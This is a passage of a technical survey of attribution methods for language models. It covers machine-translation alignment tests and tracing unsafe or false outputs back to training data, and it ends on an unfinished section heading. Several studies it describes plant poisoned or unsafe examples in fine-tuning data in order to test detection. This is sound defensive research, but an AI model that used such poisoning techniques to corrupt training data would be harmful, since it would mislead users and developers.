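Researchers tracing the cause of an error have increasingly used the faulty output as the target. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) define the task as ranking the training examples most responsible for an undesirable response, which may be harmful or factually false. Their method compares the model's internal representation of the prompt and the gradient at the first token of the response with the same quantities for each training example. To know in advance which examples were responsible, they planted the errors themselves, for instance by swapping Canada for Korea. Fine-tuned models reproduced the planted factual errors in 78% to 87% of tests.

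An earlier study, *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* (2022), contrasted each faulty output with a corrected version. When the study inserted false details into a summarisation model's training data, existing methods could not trace the resulting errors back to those details.

Output targets also let researchers test attribution on errors that nobody planted. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a model to make a generated text more likely, and separately less likely, then measures how the loss on each training example changes. The procedure is the same whether the text is true or false. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) traces the answers of a model that responds to questions about images. In its example of a wrong answer, the most influential training examples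 featured the visual details associated with that answer. A method that traces outputs should find this, but the paper compares only one right answer with one wrong one.

Some work described as error tracing provides evidence about whether a statement is true. *HART* (2026), for example, links false statements by language models to external evidence about the facts. This evidence can help a user see that a statement is false, but it doesn't identify the text that led the model to make it.

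Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, look for the phrases in a prompt that trigger an error. They generate many variations of the prompt, each of which keeps a random selection of its words, and count how often the error comes back. For a phrase $s$ and an error $o$, the strength of the association is

$$\Psi(o, s) = \log \frac{P(o \text{ in the output} \mid s \text{ in the prompt})}{P(o \text{ in the output})}$$

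If a wrong name appears in 20% of outputs when the prompt contains a given phrase, and in 2% of outputs overall, the association between the phrase and the name is log 10, or 2.30. In one example, a model names Elton John as a singer born in New York. Adding a sentence about *The Lion King*, a film he wrote songs for, makes the error more likely. Sun and colleagues also found the associations in the training corpus of the model they studied.

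The framework separates two causes of error. In the first, a phrase is much more strongly associated with the wrong answer than any phrase is with the right one, so there is a clear trigger to find. In the second, the associations are about equally strong, and the answer depends on the random draw. This often happens with questions about rare facts, where no phrase is strongly associated with either answer. An attribution method will still rank the sources even then, so an evaluator has to check whether the top scores are large enough to be meaningful.

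## Measured effects in machine translation

Some of the earliest measurements of how the choice of target affects attribution scores come from machine translation, where people can say in advance which word of the original sentence each translated word should correspond to.

### Word alignment and its error rate

In a word alignment, annotators usually mark each link between a translated word and an original word as "sure" if it is clear or "possible" if it is debatable. An evaluator can turn attribution scores into an alignment by linking each translated word to the original word with the highest score.

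The alignment error rate (AER) compares the method's links with the annotators'. If $A$ is the set of links the method proposes, $S$ the set of sure links, and $P$ the set of possible links, which includes the sure ones, then

$$\mathrm{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

Suppose annotators mark four links as sure and two more as possible. A method proposes five links, of which three are sure, one is only possible and one is wrong. Its error rate is 1 − (3 + 4)/(5 + 4), or 22%. If the annotators had left out the possible links, the same five proposals would have an error rate of 33%.

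*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) reported an early test that compared a system's attention weights with alignments between the original sentences and the system's own translations. The alignments came from fast-align, a statistical tool that doesn't use the translation system. Two years later, Ding and colleagues tested both reference translations and model outputs in the same study.

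### Forced and free decoding in one study

Ding and colleagues thought the best test would be to hand-label the systems' own translations, but that was too expensive, so they ran two other tests. In the forced-decoding test, the systems processed human translations, and the labels were human alignments. In the free-decoding test, the systems wrote their own translations, and the labels came from an automatic aligner.

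They trained a convolutional network, a recurrent network (LSTM) and a Transformer. Their attribution method takes the gradient of a translated word's probability with respect to each source word's embedding, then multiplies it by that embedding. SmoothGrad averages the result over 30 copies of the input with random noise added. The table gives error rates in percent, with forced decoding before the arrow and free decoding after it.

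| System and method | German–English | English–French | French–English | Romanian–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, attention | 38.5 → 27.4 | 23.8 → 20.7 | 27.4 → 23.6 | 40.9 → 32.5 |
| Convolutional, SmoothGrad | 27.3 → 13.7 | 21.2 → 17.0 | 18.1 → 10.6 | 32.4 → 21.4 |
| LSTM, attention | 42.8 → 33.6 | 33.7 → 32.5 | 38.0 → 32.3 | 47.1 → 36.5 |
| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 31.4 → 20.5 | 27.2 → 26.0 | 25.0 → 19.1 | 40.4 → 32.6 |
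| Transformer, attention | 53.4 → 50.2 | 48.1 → 50.4 | 48.7 → 48.5 | 51.6 → 44.9 |
| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 36.4 → 26.6 | 29.7 → 30.0 | 25.9 → 21.4 | 41.2 → 30.0 |

Free decoding had the lower error rate in 99 of the study's 108 comparisons, which cover six methods, six translation directions and three systems. All nine exceptions involve French, and eight involve the Transformer. The size of the change varies widely. For the convolutional system with SmoothGrad, the German–English error rate halved, while the error rate for Transformer attention fell by only three points.

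The main conclusion, that SmoothGrad beats attention, held for every system in every translation direction under both forced and free decoding. Closer comparisons sometimes reverse between the two. For Romanian–English with SmoothGrad, the LSTM had a slightly lower error rate than the Transformer under forced decoding (40.4 against 41.2) but a higher one under free decoding (32.6 against 30.0). Ding and colleagues attribute such reversals mainly to the Transformer's better translations, and perhaps partly to errors in the automatic labels.

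The order of attribution methods can change too. When the convolutional system translated out of English, attention narrowly beat the gradient method without smoothing under forced decoding, but lost to it under free decoding:

| Direction | Attention | Gradient without smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| English–German | 40.1 → 24.2 | 40.5 → 20.0 |
| English–French | 23.8 → 20.7 | 25.2 → 20.2 |
| English–Romanian | 38.6 → 25.6 | 39.4 → 22.8 |

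An evaluator choosing between these two methods would therefore have reached opposite conclusions from the two tests, though the forced-decoding differences are at most 1.4 points.

### Separating the labels from the target

These differences do not isolate the effect of the target, because the labels changed too. Under free decoding, an attribution method scores well by agreeing with an automatic aligner, fast-align, even where the aligner is wrong. Measured against the human labels, fast-align had an error rate of 27.0% for German and English and 10.5% for French and English, after its alignments in the two directions were combined.

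The automatic labels may also be more lenient. Ding and colleagues ran the aligner in both directions, marked links found in both as sure, and counted the rest as possible. A method is therefore not penalized for repeating a mistake the aligner made in only one direction. Scoring the human translations against automatic labels built in the same way would require no new annotation and would show how much of the improvement comes from the labels.

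Ding and colleagues offer two explanations that concern the text. A system should be more confident in its own translation, so its behaviour should be less noisy. Its translations also tend to be more literal, which makes them easier to align. Only the first concerns how the system handles text it would not have written, since more literal translations would help any aligner.

Ding and colleagues also measured the entropy of each word's attribution scores, which requires no labels and shows how widely the scores are spread over the original sentence. For German–English with SmoothGrad, average entropy was slightly lower under free decoding than under forced decoding in every system: 1.79 versus 1.89 for the convolutional system, 2.46 versus 2.54 for the LSTM, and 2.74 versus 2.76 for the Transformer. If the logarithms are natural, the convolutional system's change is like spreading credit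 evenly over 6.0 words instead of 6.6. Ding and colleagues expected forced decoding to add noise but describe the gap as minimal. Entropy doesn't measure accuracy. The Transformer's attention weights were more concentrated than its SmoothGrad scores, but the most heavily weighted word was wrong far more often.

Li, Li and colleagues (2019) provide better evidence in *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*, because they had human labels for both human translations and model outputs. They tested a Chinese–English Transformer on human translations, then hand-labelled its own translations of 200 randomly chosen sentences. Their ablation method, prediction difference, blanks out one source word at a time and measures the change in the translated word's probability. They compared it with fast-align and with an aligner that uses the Transformer's internal representations but is trained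 on fast-align's output.

| Method | Error rate on human translations | Error rate on the model's translations |
|---|---|---|
| fast-align | 36.6% | 25.2% |
| Aligner trained on fast-align's output | 38.9% | 29.8% |
| Prediction difference | 41.8% | 20.4% |

Prediction difference goes from last place to first. Li and colleagues warn against comparing error rates across the two columns, since the translations and their correct alignments differ. But fast-align gives a rough idea of how much easier the model's translations are to align, because it doesn't use the translation model. Its error rate is 11 points lower on the model's translations, while prediction difference's is 21 points lower. The extra 10 points suggest that prediction difference benefits from explaining words the model chose, as well as from easier text. This estimate is uncertain because it comes from a small sample of one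 language pair.

In the same study, Li and colleagues gave the Transformer the beginning of each human translation and checked whether its most likely next word matched the reference. For Chinese–English, the words differed in 35% of cases where prediction difference had found the right alignment, and in 49% of cases where it had not. Where the words differed, attribution for the reference word explains a word that the model would not have picked, even given the human translator's preceding words.

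### When alignment is the wrong label

Human alignments are also limited as labels, whichever translation the evaluator uses, because a model can predict some words mainly from the translation so far. In "Zheng He is a world famous navigator", the word "a" matches nothing in the Chinese sentence, and Li and colleagues attribute it mostly to the preceding "is". By their measure, about 30% of words depended more on the preceding translation than on the source sentence. For Chinese–English, prediction difference had an error rate of 63% on those words and 33% on the others. Some of its apparent errors may arise because the evaluation matches a word to the source sentence when the model predicted it mainly from the preceding translation.

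Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, replaced alignment labels with a test of faithfulness. At each position, they gave the system the beginning of the reference translation and explained the system's own most likely next word, as in the experiment by Voita and colleagues.

They then trained a separate model to predict that same word from only the words an attribution method ranked highest. Perplexity measures this model's remaining uncertainty, and a perplexity of 5 is equivalent to choosing evenly among five words. In one set of results for a Transformer, the lowest perplexity was 5.5 with the words chosen by prediction difference, 13.8 with attention and 119.5 with Ding and colleagues' gradient method without smoothing. That gradient method also did badly on the Transformer in both alignment tests, with German–English error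 rates of 77.7% and 76.7%. Its failure on the Transformer therefore does not depend on the choice of target or on alignment labels.

Ding and colleagues advise against using word alignment as a benchmark for attribution, because the correct alignment is often ambiguous. They suggest simpler tasks with clear answers, such as subject–verb agreement, which Ding and Koehn later tested.

### Moving annotations onto the model's translation

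Hand-labelling every new translation is expensive, but an evaluator can transfer existing labels from the reference to the output. Sarti and colleagues do this to test PECoRe, their method for finding which preceding sentences influenced a translation.

PECoRe first generates a translation with the preceding sentences as context. It then force-decodes the same translation without them and compares the model's probabilities at each position. In the earlier example of "elles" and "ils", the translations are "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?" with the context and "Ils sont à l'hôtel?" without it. Comparing these position by position would mix the change in pronoun with the change in word order. Forced decoding keeps "Sont-" fixed, which isolates the choice between the two pronouns.

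The human annotations, however, mark words in reference translations. In each example, they mark a French word that depends on context and the words in the preceding sentences that determine it. Sarti and colleagues use an automatic word aligner to find the matching word in the model's translation, but they acknowledge that the resulting labels are not always accurate.

The transfer is most reliable when the model's translation contains the annotated word. The table shows how often this was the case for the larger bilingual model after it was trained to use context.

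| Annotated examples | Output contains the annotated word | It does so only when the model sees the context |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns in film and television dialogue | 83% | 58% |
| Pronouns in hand-written examples | 68% | 31% |
| Ambiguous words in hand-written examples | 38% | 10% |

For ambiguous words, using the reference as the target would mean explaining a word missing from the model's translation in 62% of cases. For example, "bow" in "Hand me that bow" should be translated as "ruban" after a sentence about gift wrapping and as "arc" after one about shooting. If the model produces "arc" in the gift-wrapping case, an aligner might match it to the reference's "ruban" and carry over the label on "wrapping". A faithful attribution method would then get a lower score for showing that "wrapping" did not lead to "arc".

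A matching word doesn't guarantee a suitable label either. In 28% of the ambiguous-word examples (last column), the model found the right word even without the context, perhaps because it was the more common translation, so the annotated cue may have had little influence. Sarti and colleagues therefore also report how well PECoRe identifies context-dependent words on only the examples where context made the difference. Methods based on the annotated word's probability did well on those examples and worse on the full sets, especially for ambiguous words.

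The annotations are also incomplete. In the dialogue examples, they mark only pronouns whose gender depends on context, but the model also used earlier sentences to choose between the formal "vous" and the informal "toi". PECoRe correctly identified such words as context-dependent, but the evaluation counted them as errors.

PECoRe can still trace an error without annotations. In one passage, a mob of market women forces the king and Madame Elizabeth back to Paris. The model translates "they" in the next sentence, "they traveled back", as "elles" instead of "ils", the correct pronoun for a man and a woman. PECoRe traces "elles" to the market women.

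### Helping another model translate

Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, compare the two targets without using alignment labels. They take a trained translation system, the teacher, and compute how much each original word contributed to each word of a translation. They feed the resulting table of scores, called an attribution map, into the attention mechanism of an untrained student model. They then score the attribution method by how well the student reproduces the translation.

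The test uses either a human reference translation or the teacher's own output. In both versions, the attribution map is computed for the same translation that the student has to reproduce. The score is BLEU, which measures word and phrase overlap on a scale from 0 to 100.

Even without attribution maps, the student's translations were much closer to the teacher's than to human ones. Its BLEU scores with the teacher's output and with human references were 54.55 and 25.82 for German–English, 53.38 and 27.01 for French–English, and 59.45 and 40.68 for Arabic–English. Vamvas and Sennrich also found that machine translations were closer than human ones to what a system would produce. An evaluator who compared only final scores could therefore mistake easier text for better attribution.

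The next table shows how many points each method added to those baselines with maps from the Marian-MT teacher. In all these results, the student multiplies its own attention scores by the map, which was usually the most effective way to use it.

| Method | German–English, human reference | German–English, teacher output | French–English, human reference | French–English, teacher output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
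| Attention | 20.0 | 20.9 | 28.8 | 29.5 |
| Value zeroing | 19.9 | 19.6 | 27.1 | 29.6 |
| Layer gradient × activation | 11.8 | 15.5 | 15.1 | 23.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9.6 | 12.8 | 13.1 | 22.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 8.3 | 11.8 | 10.7 | 9.5 |
| Saliency | 8.0 | 12.0 | 10.9 | 20.1 |
| Input × gradient | 7.9 | 11.9 | 10.6 | 8.8 |
| GradientSHAP | 3.3 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 5.3 |

Value zeroing is an ablation method that removes a word's content inside the attention layers and measures how much the model's internal representations change. The last six methods in the table use gradients or closely related calculations. The ranking is nearly the same for both targets. Value zeroing and attention rank highest, GradientSHAP ranks last, and most changes in rank involve differences of less than a point.

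The gaps between methods are less stable. For French–English, saliency and input × gradient are 0.3 points apart with human references but 11.3 points apart with the teacher's output. No such gap appears for German or Arabic, so it may depend more on how individual students trained than on the target. The choice of teacher had a larger effect on the top two methods than the choice of target did. With German–English human references and maps from Marian-MT, attention and value zeroing both reached a BLEU score of 45.8. With maps from a larger multilingual teacher, attention reached 39.0 and value zeroing 51.4.

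These gains measure how useful a map is to the student, which is only indirect evidence of faithfulness. The student receives a map computed from the translation it has to reproduce, so the map may reveal information about that text. Nourbakhsh and colleagues describe this as an idealised setting and treat the scores as relative. Random maps and simple diagonal ones lowered the student's score, so the gains require meaningful maps. But the most helpful methods were also those whose top three words another Transformer could most easily learn to predict, which suggests that the gains partly reflect how well a map suits the student's architecture.

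The maps helped when the student model used them to process the original sentence. They often hurt when it used them in cross-attention, which draws on the original sentence as the model generates the translation. In the German–English test with human references, replacing the cross-attention scores with the teacher's attention map lowered BLEU from 25.8 to 15.7. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the map points to the wrong words once the student's translation departs from the one the map was made for. If so, a map made for one completion would misdirect a model that is generating a different one.

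Attention's success also seems to conflict with its poor results in the alignment tests. The choice of layers may partly explain this. Ding and colleagues took the Transformer's attention weights from the final layer, whereas Nourbakhsh and colleagues averaged them over all layers. In Li and colleagues' six-layer Chinese–English system, attention had an alignment error rate of 45% in the third layer and 92% in the last.

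Attention weights, as discussed earlier, do not depend on which word the system predicts, and Sarti and colleagues point out that the same is true of value zeroing. Switching from a human reference to the teacher's output changes the maps from these two methods only because the preceding words change. Their stable ranking is therefore weak evidence about methods that explain the choice of a particular word.

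## Measured effects in tracing outputs to training data

Researchers often test training-data attribution by planting examples in the training data and checking whether a method finds them. Two studies of unsafe training data used this approach to compare model responses and dataset text as targets.

### Unsafe examples and long responses

Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, mixed a few unsafe examples, each pairing a harmful request with a reply that complies, into 41,573 ordinary conversations. They took 97 from ToxicChat, a collection of real user conversations, and 65 from XSTest-response, a set of replies to safety test prompts. To make the unsafe examples harder to find, they also added over 100 examples with safe replies from each dataset. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on each mixture, then ranked the training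 examples by the cosine similarity between their gradients and the gradient of a set of unsafe targets.

Pan and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned model's own unsafe responses, the obvious targets for attribution, work badly when they are long, because ordinary phrasing can outweigh the few words that express the harm.

Pan and colleagues therefore used unsafe examples from the training set itself as targets. A safety classifier flags fewer than 200 candidates in the training data, and people then check them and keep the unsafe ones. For ToxicChat, the default target set has 30 examples. This is the version of their method, DABUF, for long responses. The table compares it with the same kind of search using the model's responses.

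| Model and planted data | Area under the precision-recall curve, model responses | Same, labelled examples | Unsafe examples in the top 100, model responses | Same, labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ToxicChat | 0.047 | 0.520 | 14 | 51 |
| Llama-3-8B, XSTest-response | 0.354 | 0.741 | 19 | 57 |
| Gemma-2-9B, ToxicChat | 0.041 | 0.491 | 14 | 52 |
| Gemma-2-9B, XSTest-response | 0.119 | 0.641 | 21 | 53 |

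A random ranking would score about 0.002, the share of training examples that are unsafe. The model's responses scored above this, but labelled examples scored 2 to 12 times higher than the responses did.

The two kinds of target differ in more than length. The labelled examples come from the same dataset, and even the same training set, as the examples to be found. If the 30 ToxicChat targets stay in the ranking, they could account for up to 30 of the 51 unsafe examples that DABUF found with Llama-3-8B.

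Pan and colleagues also removed DABUF's top 100 examples and retrained the models. Llama-3-8B then gave unsafe responses to 1 of 20 XSTest prompts instead of 10, and to 26 of 30 ToxicChat prompts instead of 28. They do not report the same test for the examples found with model responses, so it is unclear whether that search missed the influential examples or found influential ones that had no label.

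### Reducing the noise in a response

To test the dilution argument, Pan and colleagues used the gradient of one response token at a time as the target. With Llama-3-8B and XSTest-response, common words such as "and", "the" and "on" scored between 0.04 and 0.07, while "poison", "commit" and "weapon" scored between 0.13 and 0.27. On ToxicChat, averaging the gradients of the best tokens improved the search at first, but adding more tokens made the results worse.

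Choosing the best tokens this way requires knowing which training examples are unsafe, so the experiment shows what good selection could achieve but is not a usable method. In the same XSTest setting, whole responses scored 0.354, higher than any of the six single words. Combining many tokens and prompts evidently helped more than the common words hurt.

An evaluator can reduce the noise without such labels. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses work by Coalson and colleagues (2025) on toxic text from a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the 10% of training documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. The scores mixed the effects of shared function words, isolated unusual tokens in harmless text, and toxic passages. Coalson and colleagues then subtracted the gradients of non-toxic text, much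 as a contrastive target would, and looked for dense clusters of high-scoring tokens. These clusters made up about 2% of all tokens, and penalising them during training cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10.

Pan and colleagues kept the model's own outputs as targets when those outputs were short. In a test of gender bias, they fine-tuned models to name a person's occupation from a biography. The training data had 10,000 ordinary examples and 150 biographies of female physicians with the occupation changed to "nurse". With 50 of the model's biased answers as targets, the search scored 0.474 for Llama-3-8B and 0.530 for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.089 for a text-embedding search and about 0.015 for a random ranking. The correct answer, "physician", would have been a poor target because the planted examples taught the model to write "nurse".

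### DATE-LM's direct comparison

In their DATE-LM benchmark, Jiao and colleagues compared reference answers with model outputs as targets for five attribution methods on one model, Pythia-1b. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 ordinary conversations plus unsafe examples from one of three datasets: 97 from ToxicChat, 66 from XSTest-response or 70 from JailbreakBench.

The reference targets were held-out examples from the same unsafe datasets: 30 from ToxicChat, 10 from XSTest-response and 30 from JailbreakBench. The output targets were the Pythia-1b responses that received the highest harm score, 5 out of 5. The comparison is therefore between unsafe text from a dataset and unsafe text from the model, not between a factually correct answer and an incorrect one.

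Grad Dot takes the dot product of the gradients of the target and the training example, as TracIn does. Grad Sim uses their cosine similarity, and LESS also adjusts for the optimiser used in training. DataInf, like EK-FAC, approximates influence functions. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, with the value for the reference target before the arrow and the value for the output target after it.

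| Method | ToxicChat | XSTest-response | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad Dot | 0.084 → 0.210 | 0.483 → 0.006 | 0.999 → 0.004 |
| Grad Sim | 0.106 → 0.097 | 0.647 → 0.006 | 1.000 → 0.003 |
| LESS | 0.388 → 0.097 | 0.724 → 0.006 | 1.000 → 0.002 |
| DataInf | 0.204 → 0.100 | 0.487 → 0.006 | 0.999 → 0.004 |
| EK-FAC | 0.216 → 0.100 | 0.497 → 0.006 | 1.000 → 0.007 |
| Random ranking | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

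Jiao and colleagues give two values for LESS on ToxicChat with the reference target. Their detailed results list 0.388, but their comparison of targets lists 0.106, the same value as for Grad Sim. The average they report for LESS across the three datasets, 0.704, is consistent only with 0.388, so 0.106 is probably a copying error. If 0.388 is correct, LESS lost three quarters of its score when the target changed, whereas 0.106 would mean that its score hardly changed.

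On XSTest-response, switching to model responses reduced every method to about chance. On JailbreakBench, most scores were below chance. With 70 unsafe examples among 10,070, the score can't fall below about 0.0035, even if every unsafe example ranks last. Scores of 0.003 and 0.004 therefore suggest that the methods ranked most of the unsafe examples near the bottom, whereas a merely noisy target should have scattered them through the ranking. The 0.002 for LESS is below the minimum, so either that figure or the stated number of examples must be wrong.

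On ToxicChat, by contrast, all five methods scored about ten times chance or better with model responses as targets. Switching from reference targets to model responses barely changed Grad Sim's score and raised Grad Dot's from 0.084 to 0.210. That improvement is weak evidence for using model responses, since the other four methods did not show it. The ToxicChat scores are also erratic. With reference targets, Grad Sim scored 0.362 when the training data included safe replies to similar requests and 0.106 when it did not, although such replies should make the search harder.

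### Did the planted examples cause the responses?

Jiao and colleagues conclude that model responses are poor targets because their gradients are noisy. But the labels mark the examples the researchers planted, and Pythia-1b often gave unsafe responses even when trained without them. The next table compares models trained with and without the planted data in both studies. The DATE-LM scores are for LESS, the method closest to Pan and colleagues' own.

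| Model and planted data | Unsafe responses without planted data | Unsafe responses with planted data | Area with output targets | Area for a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, XSTest-response | 0% | 50% | 0.354 | 0.002 |
| Gemma-2-9B, XSTest-response | 70% | 100% | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3-8B, ToxicChat | 67% | 93% | 0.047 | 0.002 |
| Gemma-2-9B, ToxicChat | 83% | 90% | 0.041 | 0.002 |
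| Pythia-1b, ToxicChat | 5% | 9% | 0.097 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-1b, XSTest-response | 62% | 74% | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| Pythia-1b, JailbreakBench | 33% | 39% | 0.002 | 0.007 |

For Pythia-1b on JailbreakBench, the rate of unsafe responses was 33% without planted examples and 39% with them. Most of the unsafe responses would probably have occurred anyway, so a method that traced them correctly might rank the planted examples low. On ToxicChat, by contrast, the planted examples roughly doubled the rate, and the output targets did better than chance.

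Within each study, output targets scored higher where the planted data accounted for a larger share of the unsafe responses, as we would expect if these targets detect real influence. But the comparison covers only seven cases, with 10 to 30 test prompts each, and the two studies judged safety differently. In Pan and colleagues' study, scores with labelled targets follow the same order over a narrower range, so some datasets may just be easier to search. In DATE-LM, however, LESS with reference targets shows the reverse order, scoring highest on JailbreakBench, where the planted data accounted for the smallest share of unsafe responses.

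A retraining test supports the same conclusion. LESS separated the JailbreakBench examples almost perfectly with reference targets, so its top 30 must all have been unsafe. When Jiao and colleagues removed those 30 and retrained Pythia-1b, the rate of unsafe responses rose slightly, from 38.7% to 42.0%. The larger models became somewhat safer after the same procedure, as did Pythia-1b on the other two datasets. Still, the JailbreakBench result shows that a method can score almost perfectly on the labels even when removing its top-ranked examples has little measurable effect on what the model writes.

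The results also show that output targets can carry signal. On XSTest-response, they scored 0.354 with Llama-3-8B but no better than chance with Pythia-1b. The two studies differ in model, training data and number of planted examples, so comparing them doesn't show what caused the gap.

### Held-out references resemble the planted examples

Reference targets may also score well because they resemble the planted examples. Jiao and colleagues suggest that the near-perfect scores on JailbreakBench reflect its highly structured data. If so, a method could find the planted examples by matching the dataset's format, while Pythia-1b's own responses might look more like the ordinary conversations.

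A test in DATE-LM helps check this explanation. Jiao and colleagues added 100 safe replies to the training data, mostly refusals of requests like those in the 70 unsafe JailbreakBench examples. With reference targets, the five methods' scores fell from about 1.00 to between 0.37 and 0.48. A method that perfectly identified JailbreakBench-style examples but couldn't distinguish safe replies from unsafe ones would score about 70/170, or 0.41. The methods therefore seem to have identified the type of example much better than whether it was harmful. On XSTest-response, Grad Sim and LESS did distinguish safe replies from unsafe ones, scoring 0.60 and 0.73 where the same calculation gives 0.35.

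Gradients respond to format. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) examined the training examples closest to a given text under several methods. The closest examples by gradient often shared the text's structure or style of completion, even when they had few keywords in common with it. For one maths problem solved in steps, they also broke their problems into steps.

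The number of targets may also have differed. If the output targets on ToxicChat came from the same 30 prompts as the references, a 9.3% rate of unsafe responses would leave only about three usable targets per run. Pan and colleagues found that larger target sets improved detection on ToxicChat, so a small set could lower the score regardless of its source. To separate these explanations, an evaluator could use equal numbers of targets, rewrite the references in the model's style, and retrain the model without the top-ranked examples for each kind of target.

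### Stable targets and what they cost

Jiao and colleagues also defend reference targets as fair and reproducible, since held-out examples give every model the same test. As with factual questions, this argument is much weaker when an evaluator compares methods on one model.

The drawback is that the benchmark now tests whether a method can find more examples like the ones supplied, rather than whether it can explain what a model did. Finding similar examples may not require any estimate of influence. On Llama-3.1-8B, a baseline that compares the model's internal representations of two texts averaged 0.989 across the three datasets, while the gradient methods averaged between 0.37 and 0.63. A developer cleaning a dataset may only need to find similar examples.

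A developer investigating a complaint starts with the response. If it is long, DABUF can help only after someone has found a few unsafe training examples to use as targets. If the classifier misses a type of harm, the targets will not include it, and the search may miss it too. In their tests, Pan and colleagues planted examples from one dataset at a time, a setup they acknowledge is simpler than real training data.

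### DataDignity: the model's response, the question's label

Some newer studies start from the model's own output. In *DataDignity*, Li and colleagues trace each model's response but label the article behind the question as the correct source, whether or not the response is right.

This makes Li and colleagues' results on disguised questions hard to interpret. They disguised each question by putting it in a role-play scenario, surrounding it with irrelevant text, replacing words in it, or asking it indirectly. The table shows how often their trained ranking model placed a valid source in the top ten, averaged over nine language models.

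| Form of the question | Valid source in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Plain | 77.2% |
| Role-play | 62.5% |
| Irrelevant text added | 59.2% |
| Words replaced | 44.4% |
| Indirect | 17.7% |

A disguised question may make attribution harder, but it may also make the language model answer wrongly. If the answer is wrong, a perfect tracer of outputs need not return the labelled article. The language model's accuracy on each form of question would help separate the two effects. The ranking model's training has a similar problem. It uses pairs of a response and the article behind the question, so even a wrong response trains the model to return that article.

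Results for a single model can also vary widely with the wording of its responses. One embedding search, given only the response, found a valid source for 3.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain questions, but for 35.7% of its responses to questions with words replaced. Li and colleagues suggest that some responses to the altered questions happen to share more words with the source.

They also propose a method, SteerFuse, that combines text similarity with a measure of how far each document points the model's internal state towards the response. For a response token $y$, the exact direction is

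$$W_y - \sum_w p_w W_w = (1-p_y)\Big(W_y - \sum_{w \neq y} \frac{p_w}{1-p_y} W_w\Big)$$

Here $W_w$ is the vector the model uses to compute the logit of token $w$, and $p_w$ is that token's probability. The factor $1-p_y$ shrinks gradients for confident outputs. SteerFuse uses only $W_y$ to save computation, so confident tokens keep their full weight, but the method no longer compares $y$ with competing answers. In the museum example, a document associated with both 1912 and 1921 could score well even if it did nothing to favour 1912 over 1921.

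Li and colleagues warn that a high-ranked document is evidence of support, and that it does not prove the document caused the response.

### Tracing whole generated sentences

Berdoz and colleagues criticise earlier work for attributing human-written answers to handcrafted prompts, such as "France" after "Paris is in". They consider full sentences written by the model more realistic and more difficult to trace. Their method, DABGO, alters the model as described earlier, making a generated sentence more likely in one copy, $\theta_-$, and less likely in another, $\theta_+$. A training example $z$ gets the score

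$$\big|L(z; \theta_-) - L(z; \theta_+)\big|$$

where $L$ is the loss on that example. The method assumes that the examples most affected by training on the sentence are also the ones that most influenced it.

Making the sentence less likely contributed most of the signal. For the top three examples, that step alone scored 83% on the test described below, compared with 23% for making the sentence more likely and 101% for the two steps together. Saturation may explain part of the gap, since the sentence's gradient tends to grow with each step that makes it less likely but shrinks as it becomes more likely.

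Berdoz and colleagues take one training step on the top-ranked examples and measure how much the probability of the generated sentence changes, as a percentage of its original value. They don't use evidence labels because a generated sentence may combine facts and style from many sources. The table shows the results for the top ten examples, using small GPT-2-style models trained on Wikipedia abstracts or on books from Project Gutenberg.

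| Examples chosen by | Wikipedia | Gutenberg |
|---|---|---|
| DABGO | 78% | 355% |
| BM25 | 57% | 103% |
| Gecko | 30% | 216% |
| TrackStar | 9% | 56% |
| Random choice | 9% | 50% |

These percentages are large partly because the probability of a sentence is the product of its token probabilities, so raising each of 20 token probabilities by 3% raises the sentence's probability by 81%. The test and DABGO's score both measure the size of the change but ignore its direction, so an example that makes the sentence less likely can count as much as one that makes it more likely.

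TrackStar did little better than random choice when Berdoz and colleagues tested it on model outputs, though it clearly beat BM25 at raising the probability of reference answers in the study that introduced it. The switch from reference answers to model outputs may have contributed, but Berdoz and colleagues also used much smaller models, a different measure and a version of TrackStar without the correction based on test questions. They did not run the same methods on reference answers, so their results don't show how much the switch matters.

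Removing up to 100 top-ranked examples and retraining the Gutenberg model raised the loss on the generated sentences most when DABGO had chosen the examples. The method and this test are consistent because both use the model's output, but the test covers only four sentences.

Even these sentences depend on more than the model's probabilities. For the Wikipedia test, the software allowed only the 50 most likely tokens at each step and penalised repeated ones. Some words may appear because the penalty ruled out a more probable token. Attribution to training data can explain the probability of such a word, but the word was chosen partly because of the decoding rules.

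Researchers still use dataset text as a target. In a November 2026 comparison of 12 attribution methods, Schoenegger and Roth describe attribution as scoring contributions to a model's generation, but their test cases appear to be documents from the fine-tuning datasets with their existing completions. Across 35 fine-tuned models, rankings from gradient methods had almost no correlation with rankings from text-embedding methods. This is evidence that the methods disagree about dataset text, but they might agree more or less about text the models wrote. Matlin and colleagues argue that a claim about which data contributed to a behaviour needs a stated target and a stated change to the training data against which to measure the contribution.

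## Whose answer is scored when tracing to supplied documents

Removing a passage from the prompt takes much less compute than retraining, so evaluators who trace answers to supplied documents can directly test an explanation of the model's own answer, without evidence labels. ContextCite, AttriBoT and a newer attention-based method all explain the model's generated response.

### How ContextCite scores a response

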